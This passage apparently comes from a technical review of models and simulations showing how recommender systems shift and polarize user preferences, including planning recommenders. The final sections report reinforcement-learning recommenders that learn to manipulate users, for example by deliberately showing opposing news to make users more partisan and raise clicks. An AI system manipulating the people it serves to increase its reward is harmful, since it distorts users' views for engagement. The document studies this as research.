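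Shared content can also link opinions on unrelated topics. In one of their examples, an advertiser promotes a new product by associating it with a social issue. The advertisement has a value of 0.66 on the issue and 0.75 on the product, and the step size is 1. A person at 0.6 on the issue, with no opinion of the product, moves to 0.71 on the issue and 0.25 on the product after seeing the advertisement once. A person who starts at −0.6 on the issue, also with no opinion of the product, moves to −0.71 and −0.25. Although the advertiser only wanted to sell the product, attitudes to the product now follow attitudes to the issue, and both people hold stronger opinions on the issue than before.

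A persuader who plans ahead might not promote the target opinion directly. Hązła and colleagues show that a persuader can bring the most people to a target by finding the half of opinion space that contains the most people, gathering them around any point in it, and then steering them gradually to the target. Everyone else ends up at the opposite pole. Finding that half is computationally hard, even approximately, so a planner could fail to find the best strategy even if it knew everyone's opinions. This persuader maximizes the number of converts, not engagement, so the result doesn't show what a planning recommender would do.

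### When the poles keep moving

Gaitonde and colleagues show that the result depends on the range of content. Suppose a recommender shows everyone either a pure comedy clip or a pure politics clip, each with probability one half. Under biased assimilation with step size η, a comedy clip multiplies the comedy entry of a user's preference vector by 1 + η, and a politics clip does the same to the politics entry. The rule then rescales the vector. A user's preference therefore changes according to how many of each clip they have seen, regardless of order.

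Two users at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both like comedy but disagree about politics, and the cosine between their preferences is 0.28. With η = 0.1, once they have both seen 20 more comedy clips than politics clips, comedy dominates both preferences and the cosine is about 0.98. If they have instead seen 20 more politics clips, it is about −0.92. A lead of 20 is typical after 400 steps. However, the lead returns to zero infinitely often, and each time both users return exactly to their starting preferences.

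Gaitonde and colleagues call this weak polarization. At any late step the two users are very probably close to agreement or opposition, but they never settle there. A researcher who ran such a simulation once and looked only at the last step could report consensus or polarization, depending on the random seed. Making one kind of clip even slightly more common removes this ambiguity, because every user with some feeling about that kind then settles at liking or disliking it.

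Gaitonde and colleagues prove strong polarization, in which users do settle into agreement or opposition, in two other models. In one, the size of a user's reaction depends only on whether they like the item, not on how much. In the other, each random issue divides the population into two sides, and people move toward those on their own side and away from the rest. The content doesn't need to be uniform for the proofs to hold, but every direction must have some chance of coming up, and the comedy and politics feed doesn't meet that condition. The proof for the second model also requires a chain of influence from every person to every other.

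In more recent models, people influence each other directly, without a recommender. *Inevitability of Polarization in Geometric Opinion Exchange* (2024) proved polarization for a wide class of such models. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025) settled the previously open case of three or more topics in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*. People in these models are repelled by anyone whose opinion points the other way, so they don't tend toward consensus the way they do in many older models, where people average their opinions with those of others.

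### One item shown again and again

Personalized recommendations change the problem, since users no longer share the same content. Dean and Morgenstern begin with a recommender that shows one user the same item q at every step. Let c be the cosine between the user's preference and q. The update adds ηc of q to the preference, which raises its product with q to (1 + η)c. The squared length of the vector becomes 1 + (2η + η²)c², so after rescaling,

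new c = (1 + η)c / √(1 + (2η + η²)c²).

Squaring this, inverting it and subtracting 1 gives a much simpler rule:

1/(new c)² − 1 = (1/c² − 1) / (1 + η)².

The quantity 1/c² − 1 is zero when the user matches the item perfectly, and each showing divides it by (1 + η)². With η = 0.1 and a starting cosine of 0.5, it starts at 3 and falls to 3/1.1²⁰, or about 0.45, after ten showings. This corresponds to the cosine of about 0.83 given earlier. After 20 showings, the cosine is about 0.97.

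Dean and Morgenstern's proposition gives the exponent for a constant step size as −t, but their proof gives −2t, which is the correct exponent for checking code against the paper. Applying the update rule once moves the cosine from 0.5 to 0.536, which matches the proof, while the formula in the proposition gives 0.518. After ten showings, that formula would give a cosine of only 0.68.

Dislike grows at the same rate as liking. Indifference is an unstable fixed point, since any nonzero liking or disliking would grow.

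Even if users become harder to influence, their preferences still converge to the item if the step size shrinks slowly enough. For example, a step size of 1/(t + 10) at step t starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after ten showings. The cosine between the user's preferences and the item then rises from 0.5 to 0.76 after ten showings, 0.87 after 20 and 0.99 after 100. A simulation that gives users a shrinking step size may therefore only delay the extreme.

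### Engagement that barely depends on the item

Dean and Morgenstern measure engagement by the cosine and compare it with the maximum possible value of 1. Regret is the total shortfall over the run. If the user starts with any positive liking for an item, showing it forever leads to a regret of at most

[(1 + η)² / (η² + 2η)] × (1/c₀² − 1),

where c₀ is the starting cosine. (The proof supports this numerator. The proposition prints η² + 1 instead.) The bound doesn't contain the length of the run. The user's liking rises toward 1 so quickly that the later shortfalls add up to a finite amount.

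For a starting cosine of 0.5 and η = 0.1, the bound on total regret is about 17, and the actual total is about 4.5. An item with a starting cosine of 0.9 has a total regret of about 0.6, so choosing it over the first item increases engagement over 1,000 steps by only about 0.4 percent. The two items differ far more in their effect on the user, because the worse item turns the preference through 60 degrees and the better one through about 26.

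A crude recommender that doesn't know the user's tastes can score nearly as well on engagement as one that does. Dean and Morgenstern give it two items that point in broadly opposite directions, one the user likes and one the user dislikes. It shows one item for a while, adds up the noisy ratings, and switches to the other if the total is negative. Its expected regret grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. Engagement is therefore a poor way to compare recommenders in this model.

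These results hold only if the user still enjoys an item after seeing it hundreds of times. In a model with boredom, repeating any liked item would no longer be nearly optimal, and the choice among items would again affect engagement.

### Greedy recommendations and mode collapse

As in the earlier three-user example, a greedy recommender keeps showing each user the item that was nearest to them at the start. Under biased assimilation, the user's preferences converge to that item. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse because users who converge to the same item lose their differences.

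Suppose preferences are directions on a circle and the catalogue has items at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Under a greedy recommender, an evenly spread population will gather at these four points, with a quarter of the users at each. If all users were instead shown the same random items, they would form two opposite groups. The greedy recommender would also produce two groups if the catalogue had only two items, at 0 and 180 degrees, so the number of groups it produces depends on the catalogue.

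Dean and Morgenstern write that if there are fewer items than users, the final population will vary less than the original one. This is true of users who gather at the same item, but it may not hold for the whole population. For example, if 100 users start between 44 and 46 degrees, some on each side of the boundary at 45, they end up at two items 90 degrees apart, and variance increases greatly.

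### Using a mix of items to hold a preference in place

Dean and Morgenstern also consider a recommender designed to keep users close to their initial preferences. Repeatedly recommending the closest item fails unless that item matches the initial preference exactly, because the user keeps moving toward it. Choosing at random among suitable items can work, because their pulls to either side of the initial preference cancel out.

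Suppose one item lies 30 degrees to the left of the user's initial preference and another 30 degrees to the right, and the recommender picks each one half the time. With step size η, the part of the preference along its initial direction grows by 0.75η per step on average before rescaling, while any sideways part grows by only 0.25η. A preference that drifts to one side therefore tends to return to its initial direction.

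This works only if the items are close enough together. When they are 45 degrees to each side of the initial preference, the forward and sideways parts of the user's preference both grow by 0.5η, so nothing returns the user to the initial preference, as in the comedy and politics feed. At 60 degrees, the sideways part grows faster. A user who by chance moves a little to the left then likes the left item more and the right item less, and ends up about 90 degrees from the initial preference.

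In general, the recommender needs to recommend each item with a probability that makes the initial preference the direction that grows fastest on average. Dean and Morgenstern show how to check whether a catalogue allows this and how to calculate the probabilities. The preference then converges to the chosen direction with high probability if users' step sizes shrink over time, but keeps fluctuating if the step size is constant.

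This stability lowers engagement somewhat. A user held between two items, each 30 degrees from their preference, gives about 0.87 per step, while a user who has converged to one repeated item gives almost 1. The recommender must also be given the initial preference or infer it from ratings, and every item it shows to collect those ratings changes the user's preference.

### Interests that grow without limit

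The models above rescale preferences to length one. Jiang and colleagues instead let interest in an item take any value, so an extreme preference keeps growing. They prove conditions for weak and strong degeneracy. In weak degeneracy, the distance from the starting interests eventually exceeds any given level but may fall back. In strong degeneracy, the distance eventually stays above any given level.

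Both theorems concern a single item that the recommender shows infinitely often. Weak degeneracy requires only a technical continuity condition and that interest always has some chance of rising when it is above some threshold and of falling when it is below it. Strong degeneracy also requires that no single change in interest exceeds a fixed size, and that interest rises on average by at least a fixed amount when it is high enough and falls on average by at least that amount when it is low enough.

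Weak degeneracy can take too long to matter in practice. Suppose a user with interest μ clicks with probability σ(μ), and each click lowers interest by 0.01 while each non-click raises it by 0.01. This might happen with an item that quickly becomes boring. Interest then tends back to 0 and usually stays within about 0.1 of it. The weak theorem still applies because interest has some chance of rising at every level, but a user starting at 0 would need more than 10²⁰ showings on average to reach an interest of 1.

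If a click instead raises interest by 0.01 and a non-click lowers it by the same amount, the strong theorem applies. The user's interest goes to positive or negative infinity, and chance in the early steps can decide which. A user who starts at 0.1 ends up with unlimited interest about 84 percent of the time and unlimited dislike about 16 percent of the time. Dean and Morgenstern's user could never switch between interest and dislike in this way, because their rule contains no randomness when the recommender repeats one item.

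Once a user's interest is high, even unlimited further growth barely changes their behavior. A user with an interest of 5 already clicks more than 99 percent of the time, so a rise to 50 adds less than one percentage point. Researchers who use this model should report click probabilities as well as distance, because the distance can keep growing after the click probability has almost stopped changing.

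### Five recommenders over 5,000 steps

Jiang and colleagues simulate one user and 100 items, with the user's initial interest μ in each item drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The recommender shows five items at each step, and the user clicks on each with probability σ(μ). Each item has its own increment δ, drawn uniformly from −0.01 to 0.01, which the simulator adds to the user's interest in that item after a click and subtracts otherwise.

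Two of the recommenders learn from clicks. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item, given the evidence so far, and shows the items with the highest draws. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, adds a bonus to the estimated click rate of items it has shown less often. Another picks items at random. The greedy "oracle" receives the user's current interests and shows the five items that interest the user most, while the "optimal oracle" shows the five items with the largest δ.

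Over 5,000 steps and 30 runs, the optimal oracle moved interests furthest, followed by the greedy oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and random choice. The random recommender shows each item at only about 5 percent of steps, so no single interest changes quickly. The greedy oracle starts with the user's favorites. It stops recommending those with a negative δ as the user loses interest in them, but it can keep recommending those with a small positive δ even though interest in other items would have grown faster.

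The optimal oracle ignores whether the user likes the items, although Jiang and colleagues say that it maximizes long-term engagement. If an item starts at −0.5 and has a δ of 0.01, the user mostly declines to click, and interest almost certainly keeps falling. About half the items start below zero, and their results show this recommender driving interests both up and down. A true planner would choose items that the user already likes a little and whose appeal will grow quickly. The gap between the two oracles therefore shows that selecting the most changeable interests speeds up drift, but not how much drift would result from planning for engagement.

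In the simulation, adding a little random noise to the greedy oracle's ranking unexpectedly made drift faster, because the noise let it find items with a larger δ. Adding more noise then slowed drift. A less accurate myopic recommender can therefore change its users more than an accurate one.

Jiang and colleagues recommend continued exploration and a growing catalogue, because strong degeneracy requires a recommender to keep showing the same item. When the number of available items grew with the square root of time, interests stopped drifting away under random choice and nearly stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling required the catalogue to grow in proportion to time. Under both oracles, interests degenerated at every growth rate tested. The remedy assumes that a person's interest in one item is independent of their interest in others. If a person likes conspiracy videos in general, a steady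 supply of new ones doesn't prevent that taste from growing.

Forgetting can limit how much interest grows, even with a fixed catalogue. In *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) adapted the model so that a click always increases interest, by 0.005 on average. Adding zero-mean random noise to the user's interests slowed their growth but didn't stop it, while occasional resets did. If interest has a 1 percent chance at each step of being reset to a random value averaging 0, its expected value stays below about 0.5 instead of growing indefinitely.

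### A recommender that learns from amplified preferences

Kalimeris and colleagues criticize Jiang and colleagues for treating items as independent, because recommenders use reactions to one item to predict reactions to similar ones. In their model, the recommender gives each item x the score u·x, where u is its estimate of the user's tastes. It picks items by the logit formula, which favors high scores, and adjusts u after each response. The user likes positively scored items slightly more than the recommender predicts and negatively scored ones slightly less.

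The average update in this model can be written as

new u = u + Σ kₓ(u·x)x,

where the sum runs over all items and each kₓ is positive. This is biased assimilation again, averaged over the catalogue and without the rescaling. The squared length of u grows by at least 2Σkₓ(u·x)², which is positive if any item has a nonzero score. Kalimeris and colleagues assume that the items' features span every dimension of taste, so some item always does unless u is zero. Zero is therefore the only fixed point, and it is unstable. Any nonzero estimate gets longer at every step, whatever learning rate the recommender uses.

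An estimate that always grows may not grow far. For a single item of length one, with a user sensitivity of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the score takes about 500 average updates to rise from 0.7 to 2 and more than 70,000 more to reach 3, because the drift function shrinks quickly at high scores. If the learning rate also decreases over time, the score can keep rising forever without passing a fixed limit. The proof rules out a resting point but doesn't establish that users become extreme within any particular time.

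The result also depends on the user always staying ahead of the recommender's estimate. If the sensitivity is zero, the recommender's predictions are correct on average and every estimate is a fixed point. Facebook (2021) therefore limits the conclusion to "certain user behaviors" in its summary of the research.

Reinforcement also has to be strong enough to overcome whatever pulls users back. *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* models a person who repeatedly encounters the same mix of views, with a parameter b for how strongly the person favors views they already hold. If b is above 1, the person moves away from a threshold opinion and ends up at 0 or 1, depending on which side of it they start. If b is below 1, the person gradually returns to the threshold from either side, even though they still favor views like their own.

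## Mathematical results where preferences settle at moderate values

If users stay attached to their initial opinion, the attachment pulls them back harder the further their opinion moves. Randomness in the recommender's choices weakens reinforcement, because users see some content from the other side. Either effect can keep preferences away from the extremes, but users may still settle far from where they began, or on the other side of the issue.

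### One user with two possible outcomes

Suppose a user's opinion lies between −1 and 1 and follows a Friedkin-Johnsen rule:

next opinion = 0.3 × initial opinion + 0.5 × present opinion + 0.2 × recommended position.

If the recommender keeps showing the same position p, the opinion stops changing when the next opinion equals the present one, which happens at

0.6 × initial opinion + 0.4p.

Each step halves the remaining distance to this fixed point, so the user is nearly there after five steps.

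Suppose the catalogue contains only the positions +1 and −1, and the recommender shows whichever has the same sign as the user's opinion. A user with an initial opinion of 0.2 then has two stable fixed points, 0.52 and −0.28. The recommender keeps showing +1 to a user at 0.52 and −1 to a user at −0.28.

A recommender that correctly identifies the user's side from the start moves the user's opinion to 0.52. But if it mistakenly shows −1 at the first step, the opinion falls to −0.04. The user is then on the negative side, so the recommender will keep showing −1 even if it makes no further mistakes, and the opinion will settle at −0.28.

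Later mistakes matter less, as in the earlier three-user example. Moving a user who has settled at 0.52 to the negative side takes two wrong recommendations in a row, which lower the opinion to 0.12 and then −0.08, but a single +1 recommendation raises a user at −0.28 back to 0.12. If the recommender always knows the user's current side but shows the opposite position 5 percent of the time, the user spends only about 5 percent of the time on the negative side in the long run. Exploration therefore mostly corrects the early mistake, provided the recommender responds to the user's current opinion rather than an average over the whole history.

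The negative fixed point exists only if 0.6 times the initial opinion, minus 0.4, is below zero, which means the initial opinion must be below two thirds. For example, a user who starts at 0.7 and sees only −1 would approach 0.02, so the opinion would never become negative. In general, if α is the weight on the initial opinion and γ is the weight on the recommended position, the second fixed point disappears when the initial opinion is further from zero than γ/α.

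The two outcomes also depend on the catalogue. If the recommender can show exactly the user's present opinion, a user who starts at 0.2 stays there. If a mistake moves the opinion away from 0.2, the distance shrinks by 30 percent at each step. If only +1 and −1 are available, the recommender could keep the average opinion at 0.2 by showing +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, but the opinion would fluctuate around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.23.

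### Learning a user's side from clicks

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), by Rossi and colleagues, studies a recommender that does not observe the user's opinion. It describes its model as one of the first in which opinions and recommendations influence each other. A user with opinion x clicks on an article at position p with probability ½ + ½xp, so a user at 0.2 clicks on 60 percent of +1 articles and 40 percent of −1 articles. The recommender first shows each position once, in random order. After that, it favors the position with the higher click rate so far and shows the other with probability ε, which is 0.05 in most of the simulations.

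Two trial articles provide little information. With the weights in the example above, the user clicks only on the −1 article about 17 percent of the time and only on the +1 article about 35 percent of the time. The rest of the time, the user clicks on both or neither, so the two positions tie. Later clicks can correct a wrong start, but each −1 article also moves the user toward −1.

If one position stays in the lead, the average opinion approaches

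[α × initial opinion ± γ(1 − 2ε)] / (α + γ),

with a plus sign if +1 leads and a minus sign if −1 leads. In the example, the two values are 0.48 and −0.24. A user at −0.24 clicks on 62 percent of −1 articles and 38 percent of +1 articles, so the recommender's belief that this user prefers −1 is now correct. The overall click rate is about 61 percent, compared with 50 percent under random recommendations. If the user's opinion had stayed at 0.2, a recommender favoring +1 would have achieved only 59 percent. The click rate therefore gives no sign that the recommender initially misjudged the user.

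Randomness makes the second outcome possible for fewer users. The threshold for the initial opinion becomes (γ/α)(1 − 2ε), which is 0.6 in the example. For the user who starts at 0.2, the negative outcome is no longer possible when ε exceeds 0.35.

Rossi and colleagues derive the average opinions by assuming that one position has led ever since the trial, but they don't prove that every run develops a lasting leader or that users beyond the threshold always end up on their own side. They test the threshold with 1,000 simulations of 5,000 steps for each initial opinion, using α = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, and the results match it closely.

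Users who settle at a moderate opinion can still have become more extreme. Under the formula, users who stay on their own side end up further from zero than they started if their initial opinion is within 1 − 2ε of zero, whatever the values of α and γ. With ε = 0.05, only those who start more than 0.9 from zero become less extreme.

Reducing drift can also cost a lot of engagement. Let Δ be the opinion distortion, measured from the random baseline as before. For the user in the example, if +1 leads, Rossi and colleagues' formula for the gain in click rate over random articles becomes

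0.15Δ + 1.25Δ².

With ε = 0.05, Δ is 0.36 and the gain is about 22 percentage points. Raising ε to 0.275 halves Δ but cuts the gain by more than two thirds, to about 7 points.

In this model, an article changes the user's opinion even if the user only sees the headline. Rossi and colleagues call this assumption conservative, because people influenced only by articles they clicked on would mostly see their existing views confirmed. Whether it is conservative depends on the baseline. If the opinion in the example changed only after a click, it would average 0.2 under random articles and about 0.5 when +1 led. The final opinion would be slightly more extreme than 0.48, but it would be about 0.3 from the random baseline instead of 0.36.

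Rossi and colleagues' recommender requires only a record of which articles it showed and which ones the user clicked. Their formulas, however, assume exact, unchanging rules for how the user clicks and updates their opinion, and cover only a single user with no social connections.

### A learner that assumes fixed tastes

The thesis *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* studies a recommender that wrongly treats its user's preference as constant. It therefore gives old ratings as much weight as new ones when it estimates the preference from noisy ratings and the known features of every item. It chooses items by the logit formula, with β setting how strongly it favors items with high predicted ratings.

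The user's preference changes through mere exposure. There is no anchor, but the steps shrink over time, roughly in proportion to 1/t. The thesis justifies the shrinking steps by citing research in which early experiences shaped people's preferences most.

Because the steps become small, the long-run behavior follows a smooth path that averages out the random choices. Fixed points on this path satisfy

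y = Σ πₖ(y)xₖ,

where y is the user's preference, xₖ is the feature vector of item k, and πₖ(y) is the probability of recommending that item when the estimated preference is y. In other words, the user's preference equals the average of what the recommender shows. This equation always has at least one solution. The recommender's estimate also equals the user's preference there, even though the recommender wrongly assumes that preferences never change. Accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that a recommender has left its users' tastes alone.

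With two items at +1 and −1, the equation becomes

y = tanh(βy),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. If β is at most 1, the only solution is 0. Every user ends up neutral, including one who started at 0.8, so randomness has prevented extreme preferences by making everyone alike. Above 1, two more solutions appear, and the initial preference can affect which one the user approaches. They are at ±0.66 when β is 1.2 and ±0.96 when β is 2.

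The thesis states that all solutions are locally stable, but in this example 0 is unstable when β is above 1. A slightly positive estimate makes the recommender show +1 more often, which moves the user further from 0. The proof omits this effect when it approximates the system near a fixed point. Simulations of this example with β above 1 should therefore show users moving away from 0.

The thesis also proves that there is only one solution if β is less than 2/‖W‖², where W is the matrix of item features and ‖W‖ is its largest singular value. For the two items at +1 and −1, this formula gives the exact threshold of 1. For other catalogues, it can give a value far below the actual threshold. In the thesis's simulation of three items at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the formula again gives 1, but users with different initial preferences converged to the same point when β was 7 and separated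 when it was 8.

Adding an anchor lets a recommender favor high predicted ratings much more strongly before a second outcome appears. Suppose the user from the first example, who starts at 0.2, has a recommender that sees the present opinion and chooses between +1 and −1 by the logit formula. If each recommendation is replaced by its average, the fixed points satisfy

x = 0.12 + 0.4 tanh(βx).

There is only one solution until β reaches about 5.4. At that value, the recommender shows +1 to a user at 0.2 about 90 percent of the time.

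### How much weight engagement can have

In Mariano and Frasca's March 2026 paper, the planning recommender has far more information: everyone's current opinions, how strongly each person is anchored, who influences whom, and how opinions on different topics affect one another. Mariano and Frasca study whether a planner with perfect information and a given objective will keep opinions stable.

In a version of their model with one user, one topic, and equal weights on the anchor and the content, the opinion x changes at the rate

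(x₀ − x) + (u − x),

where x₀ is the initial opinion and u is the recommended position. The planner minimizes the total over time of

Px² + D(x − x₀)² − Exu + Su².

P penalizes extreme opinions and D penalizes distance from the opinion the user would have without the recommender. E rewards engagement, measured as the product of the opinion and the recommended position, and S penalizes strong content. Mariano and Frasca prove that opinions settle under the best policy if

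P + D > E²/(4S).

This condition comes from finding the best content at a single moment. For a given opinion x, the content u = Ex/(2S) minimizes the present cost, lowering it by E²x²/(4S). If P + D is larger than E²/(4S), the penalties outweigh the engagement from extreme opinions.

The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary. If P and D are both 0.5 and S is 1, it guarantees stability when E is below 2. Keeping the user at a very extreme opinion x requires content at about 2x, which gives a cost of about (5 − 2E)x². More extreme opinions therefore reduce the planner's cost only when E is above 2.5. A myopic recommender with the same objective always shows content at Ex/2, so opinions grow without limit only when E is above 4. The table shows where a user with an initial opinion of 0.2 settles.

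| Engagement weight E | Myopic recommender | Planning recommender |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2.4 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.40 | No optimum |

With E = 3, the myopic recommender moves the user's opinion from 0.2 to 0.4, while the planner can always improve its objective by making the opinion more extreme. Stability also doesn't guarantee moderation, since at E = 2.4 the planner would lead the user to a stable opinion of 1.3, which is off the usual scale.

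The model allows such values because it does not limit opinions or content. If content had to lie between −1 and 1, no recommender could keep this user above 0.6, which is halfway between the initial opinion and the strongest content. In a simulation with bounded content, a planner that weights engagement too heavily would show the strongest content available instead of making opinions grow forever. Mariano and Frasca acknowledge the lack of constraints on recommendations as a limitation.

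An optimal policy can exist and still make opinions unstable. In a one-topic version of one of their examples, the initial opinion is 0 and the cost is

6.25x² − 5xu + u² = (2.5x − u)².

The planner can keep its objective at zero, the lowest possible value, by always showing content at 2.5x. The opinion then grows at the rate 0.5x. The objective stays at zero however extreme the opinion becomes, so minimizing it does not limit the drift.

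In another example, where one topic has the cost 8x² − 6xu + u², there is no optimum. Setting the content u to 3x makes the opinion x grow at the rate x and adds −x² to the total cost per unit of time, so the total keeps falling the longer this continues. The March paper says that the best possible cost is finite but that no policy attains it, which is true only if the opinion must eventually return to zero.

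Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, add a penalty on the squared distance between the recommended position and the user's current opinion. In the table's example, with a penalty weight of 1, their revised condition still guarantees stability only for E below 2, although direct calculation shows that the planner's actual limit rises from 2.5 to 3. Researchers whose objective fails the general condition should therefore test their own model directly before concluding that it is unstable. The paper also finds that the constant pull of users' initial opinions can create a separate problem, and that a fixed adjustment to the recommendations can compensate for this pull only under a further algebraic condition.

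For objectives that satisfy the stability condition, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) solves the planner's problem in two steps. It first calculates the best long-run opinions and recommendations, then a rule that brings users to that state. Under this rule, each recommendation may depend on every user's opinion in the network, so the paper also gives rules that use only some users' opinions, though these can perform worse.

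Even the restricted rules require direct access to opinions, which platforms don't have. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* instead estimates opinions and clicking behavior from clicks alone, but its guarantee is weaker. It covers stability only around solutions that are better than nearby alternatives. The paper also assumes that opinions would settle quickly under any fixed set of recommendations, which rules out users whose preferences keep reinforcing themselves.

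## Simulations in which planning moves preferences further

Planning can shift simulated users' preferences further than myopic recommendation does when some kinds of users engage more than others and recommendations can turn one kind into another. Carroll and colleagues compared the two recommenders directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained only a planner, but their experiment shows more clearly what the planner recommends at each stage.

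### Moving users to where they choose more consistently

In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, each preference is a direction on a circle divided into 36 steps of 10 degrees. Each item also has a direction, and its value to a user is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the user's preference. For a user at 130 degrees, an item at 130 is worth 1, one at 190 is worth 0.5 and one at 310 is worth −1. The catalogue covers the circle evenly. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

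The consistency parameter β has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a higher peak of 4 at 270 degrees. A typical user starts 50 degrees from the lower peak and 140 degrees from the higher one. Every user must choose one item from every slate, so the recommender can increase engagement only by getting users to choose items they value more. When a slate covers the circle evenly, the chosen items have an average value of 0.45 for a user at 80 degrees and 0.86 for a user at 270 degrees.

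A slate that suits the user narrows this gap. The recommenders choose among six slates, each concentrated around a different direction with a standard deviation of 60 degrees. If a slate is centered exactly on the user's preference, the average value is about 0.74 at the lower peak and 0.89 at the higher one. A user with a β of 0, who picks at random, would average 0.58 from the same slate.

A rough calculation shows why a planning recommender would shift users' preferences. Suppose users near 130 degrees pick at random. A recommender that always centers the slate on their preference gets about 5.8 units of engagement over ten steps. A second recommender shows slates centered 50 degrees ahead of the user's preference, in the direction of 270 degrees, for the first three steps and gets 0.37 per step. If this brings the user to the higher peak, each of the remaining seven steps yields 0.89,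 for a total of about 7.4. The second recommender gets about 0.6 units less than the first over the first three steps and makes up the difference in the next two.

Carroll and colleagues trained both recommenders identically except for the discount factor. In the main comparison, both received estimates of the user's preferences calculated from the true update rule, which a real platform would not have. The table gives totals per run, averaged over 1,000 runs, with standard errors below 0.1.

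| How the chosen items are scored | Myopic | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| By the user's preference at each step (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| By the user's initial preference | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| By the preference the user would have had under random slates | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The highest possible score over ten steps is 10. The planner got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic recommender, but the items its users chose would have been worth close to zero in total under their initial preferences. Early choices that suited those preferences may have offset later ones that did not. For example, an item at 270 degrees is worth −0.77 to someone whose preference is still at 130 degrees.

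The myopic recommender also changed users considerably. Its score fell by about two thirds when the same choices were judged by users' initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues' plots show that it pushed users toward the same region as the planner did, but to a much smaller degree. The planner also gathered users more tightly there, making them more alike.

Random slates left preferences more spread out and moved them toward the other peak, at 80 degrees, which is why the planner scores even lower against the random baseline than against initial preferences. An item at 270 degrees is worth −0.98 to a user at 80 degrees, compared with −0.77 to a user at 130 degrees.

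D, the drift measure introduced earlier, is the first row of the table minus the second. It is 3.72 for the myopic recommender and 7.57 for the planner. Against the random baseline, the figures are 3.70 and 8.58. By this measure, the myopic recommender produced a little under half as much drift as the planner.

However, D probably exaggerates how much further the planner moved users, because D also rises when users choose more consistently. Dividing the second row by the first partly corrects for this and gives 0.35 for the myopic recommender and −0.01 for the planner. If choices are scattered evenly on both sides of the user's current preference, each ratio is the average cosine between current and initial preferences, weighted toward steps with higher engagement. The planner still moved users further, but the difference looks smaller than the doubling of D suggests.

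Carroll and colleagues also describe the planner as 35 percent worse than the myopic recommender. That figure compares the sums of all three rows, which are 6.33 for the planner and 9.69 for the myopic recommender. Because the sum counts the planner's extra engagement in its favor, the figure measures overall performance, not how much drift planning added.

The experiment does not show why the myopic recommender moved users toward the higher peak. Users who happened to drift that way may have chosen more consistently, and slates that matched their new preferences may then have kept them there. Repeating the experiment with the same β everywhere on the circle would test this, but it would also remove the main factor that leads the planner to favor one region over another.

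Carroll and colleagues caution that they chose this setup so that a planner would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. All users start in the same area, the highest-reward region is far away, and random recommendations move users toward a different region. If random recommendations had moved users toward the highest-reward region instead, the planner would probably have pushed them the same way, so its drift relative to the random baseline would have been smaller. Preferences must also change quickly for planning to be worthwhile within ten steps. The simulation does not tie a step to any length of time, so it provides no evidence of how long such a change would take in real people.

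Since a platform cannot observe preferences, Carroll and colleagues also evaluated the same planner with their learned model of users, trained on 7,500 simulated histories. The model estimated engagement at 5.58 instead of 7.49, and the score under initial preferences at 1.28 instead of −0.08. An audit based on these estimates would have found a D of 4.3, more than 40 percent below the true value. The model still correctly ranked this planner below one trained with penalties on preference shifts.

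### Provoking users to make them more partisan

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that chooses between left-wing, centrist and right-wing news sources. Their five users begin with different probabilities of clicking on an article from each source.

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
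| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

When a left-wing or right-wing user sees an article from the other side, the simulator multiplies the user's probability of clicking on articles from their own side by a random factor that averages more than 1. This happens whether or not the user clicks on the opposing article. No other probabilities change, and the centrist user is unaffected. Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization. They call the rule a great simplification, intended to test whether a recommender would exploit such an effect.

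The paper doesn't give the average size of the factor. It caps click probabilities at 0.75 in the main text but at 1 in the appendix's formal definition. Anyone repeating the experiment should check both settings in the published code.

Suppose the factor is always 1.1 and the limit is 0.75. If the recommender shows the strong left user 30 left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them, but the user's probability of clicking on a left-wing article rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The remaining 23 left-wing articles then get about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. A planner that knows the user's type and the rule could get about 50 percent more clicks by showing the right-wing articles first.

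Kasirzadeh and Evans' Q-learning planner has to find this strategy by trial and error, using only its counts of recommendations and clicks. After training the planner, the researchers tested it on each user over 10,000 runs of 30 recommendations.

For the first quarter of the run, the planner mostly shows left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, apparently to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mainly shows them right-wing articles, even though they rarely click on them. In the second half it mostly shows left-wing articles, which the users have become more likely to click. It does the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist user, whom it cannot polarize, it mostly recommends content that suits the user's initial preferences.

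These stages can overlap. Every user begins with the same empty record, so the planner can't tailor its first recommendation. If it first recommends a left-wing article to a right-wing user, it learns something about that user but also polarizes them.

The planner, trained on five users, followed the same three stages with four new users, including some with more extreme preferences. It learned similar strategies when the researchers retrained it.

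Kasirzadeh and Evans did not run a myopic control, but we can infer from the click probabilities how one would behave. Users are always more likely to click an article from their own side, so a myopic recommender that knew a user's type would never show an article from the other side and would cause no polarization. The planner shows right-wing articles even after identifying a user as left-wing, which is therefore good evidence of planning.

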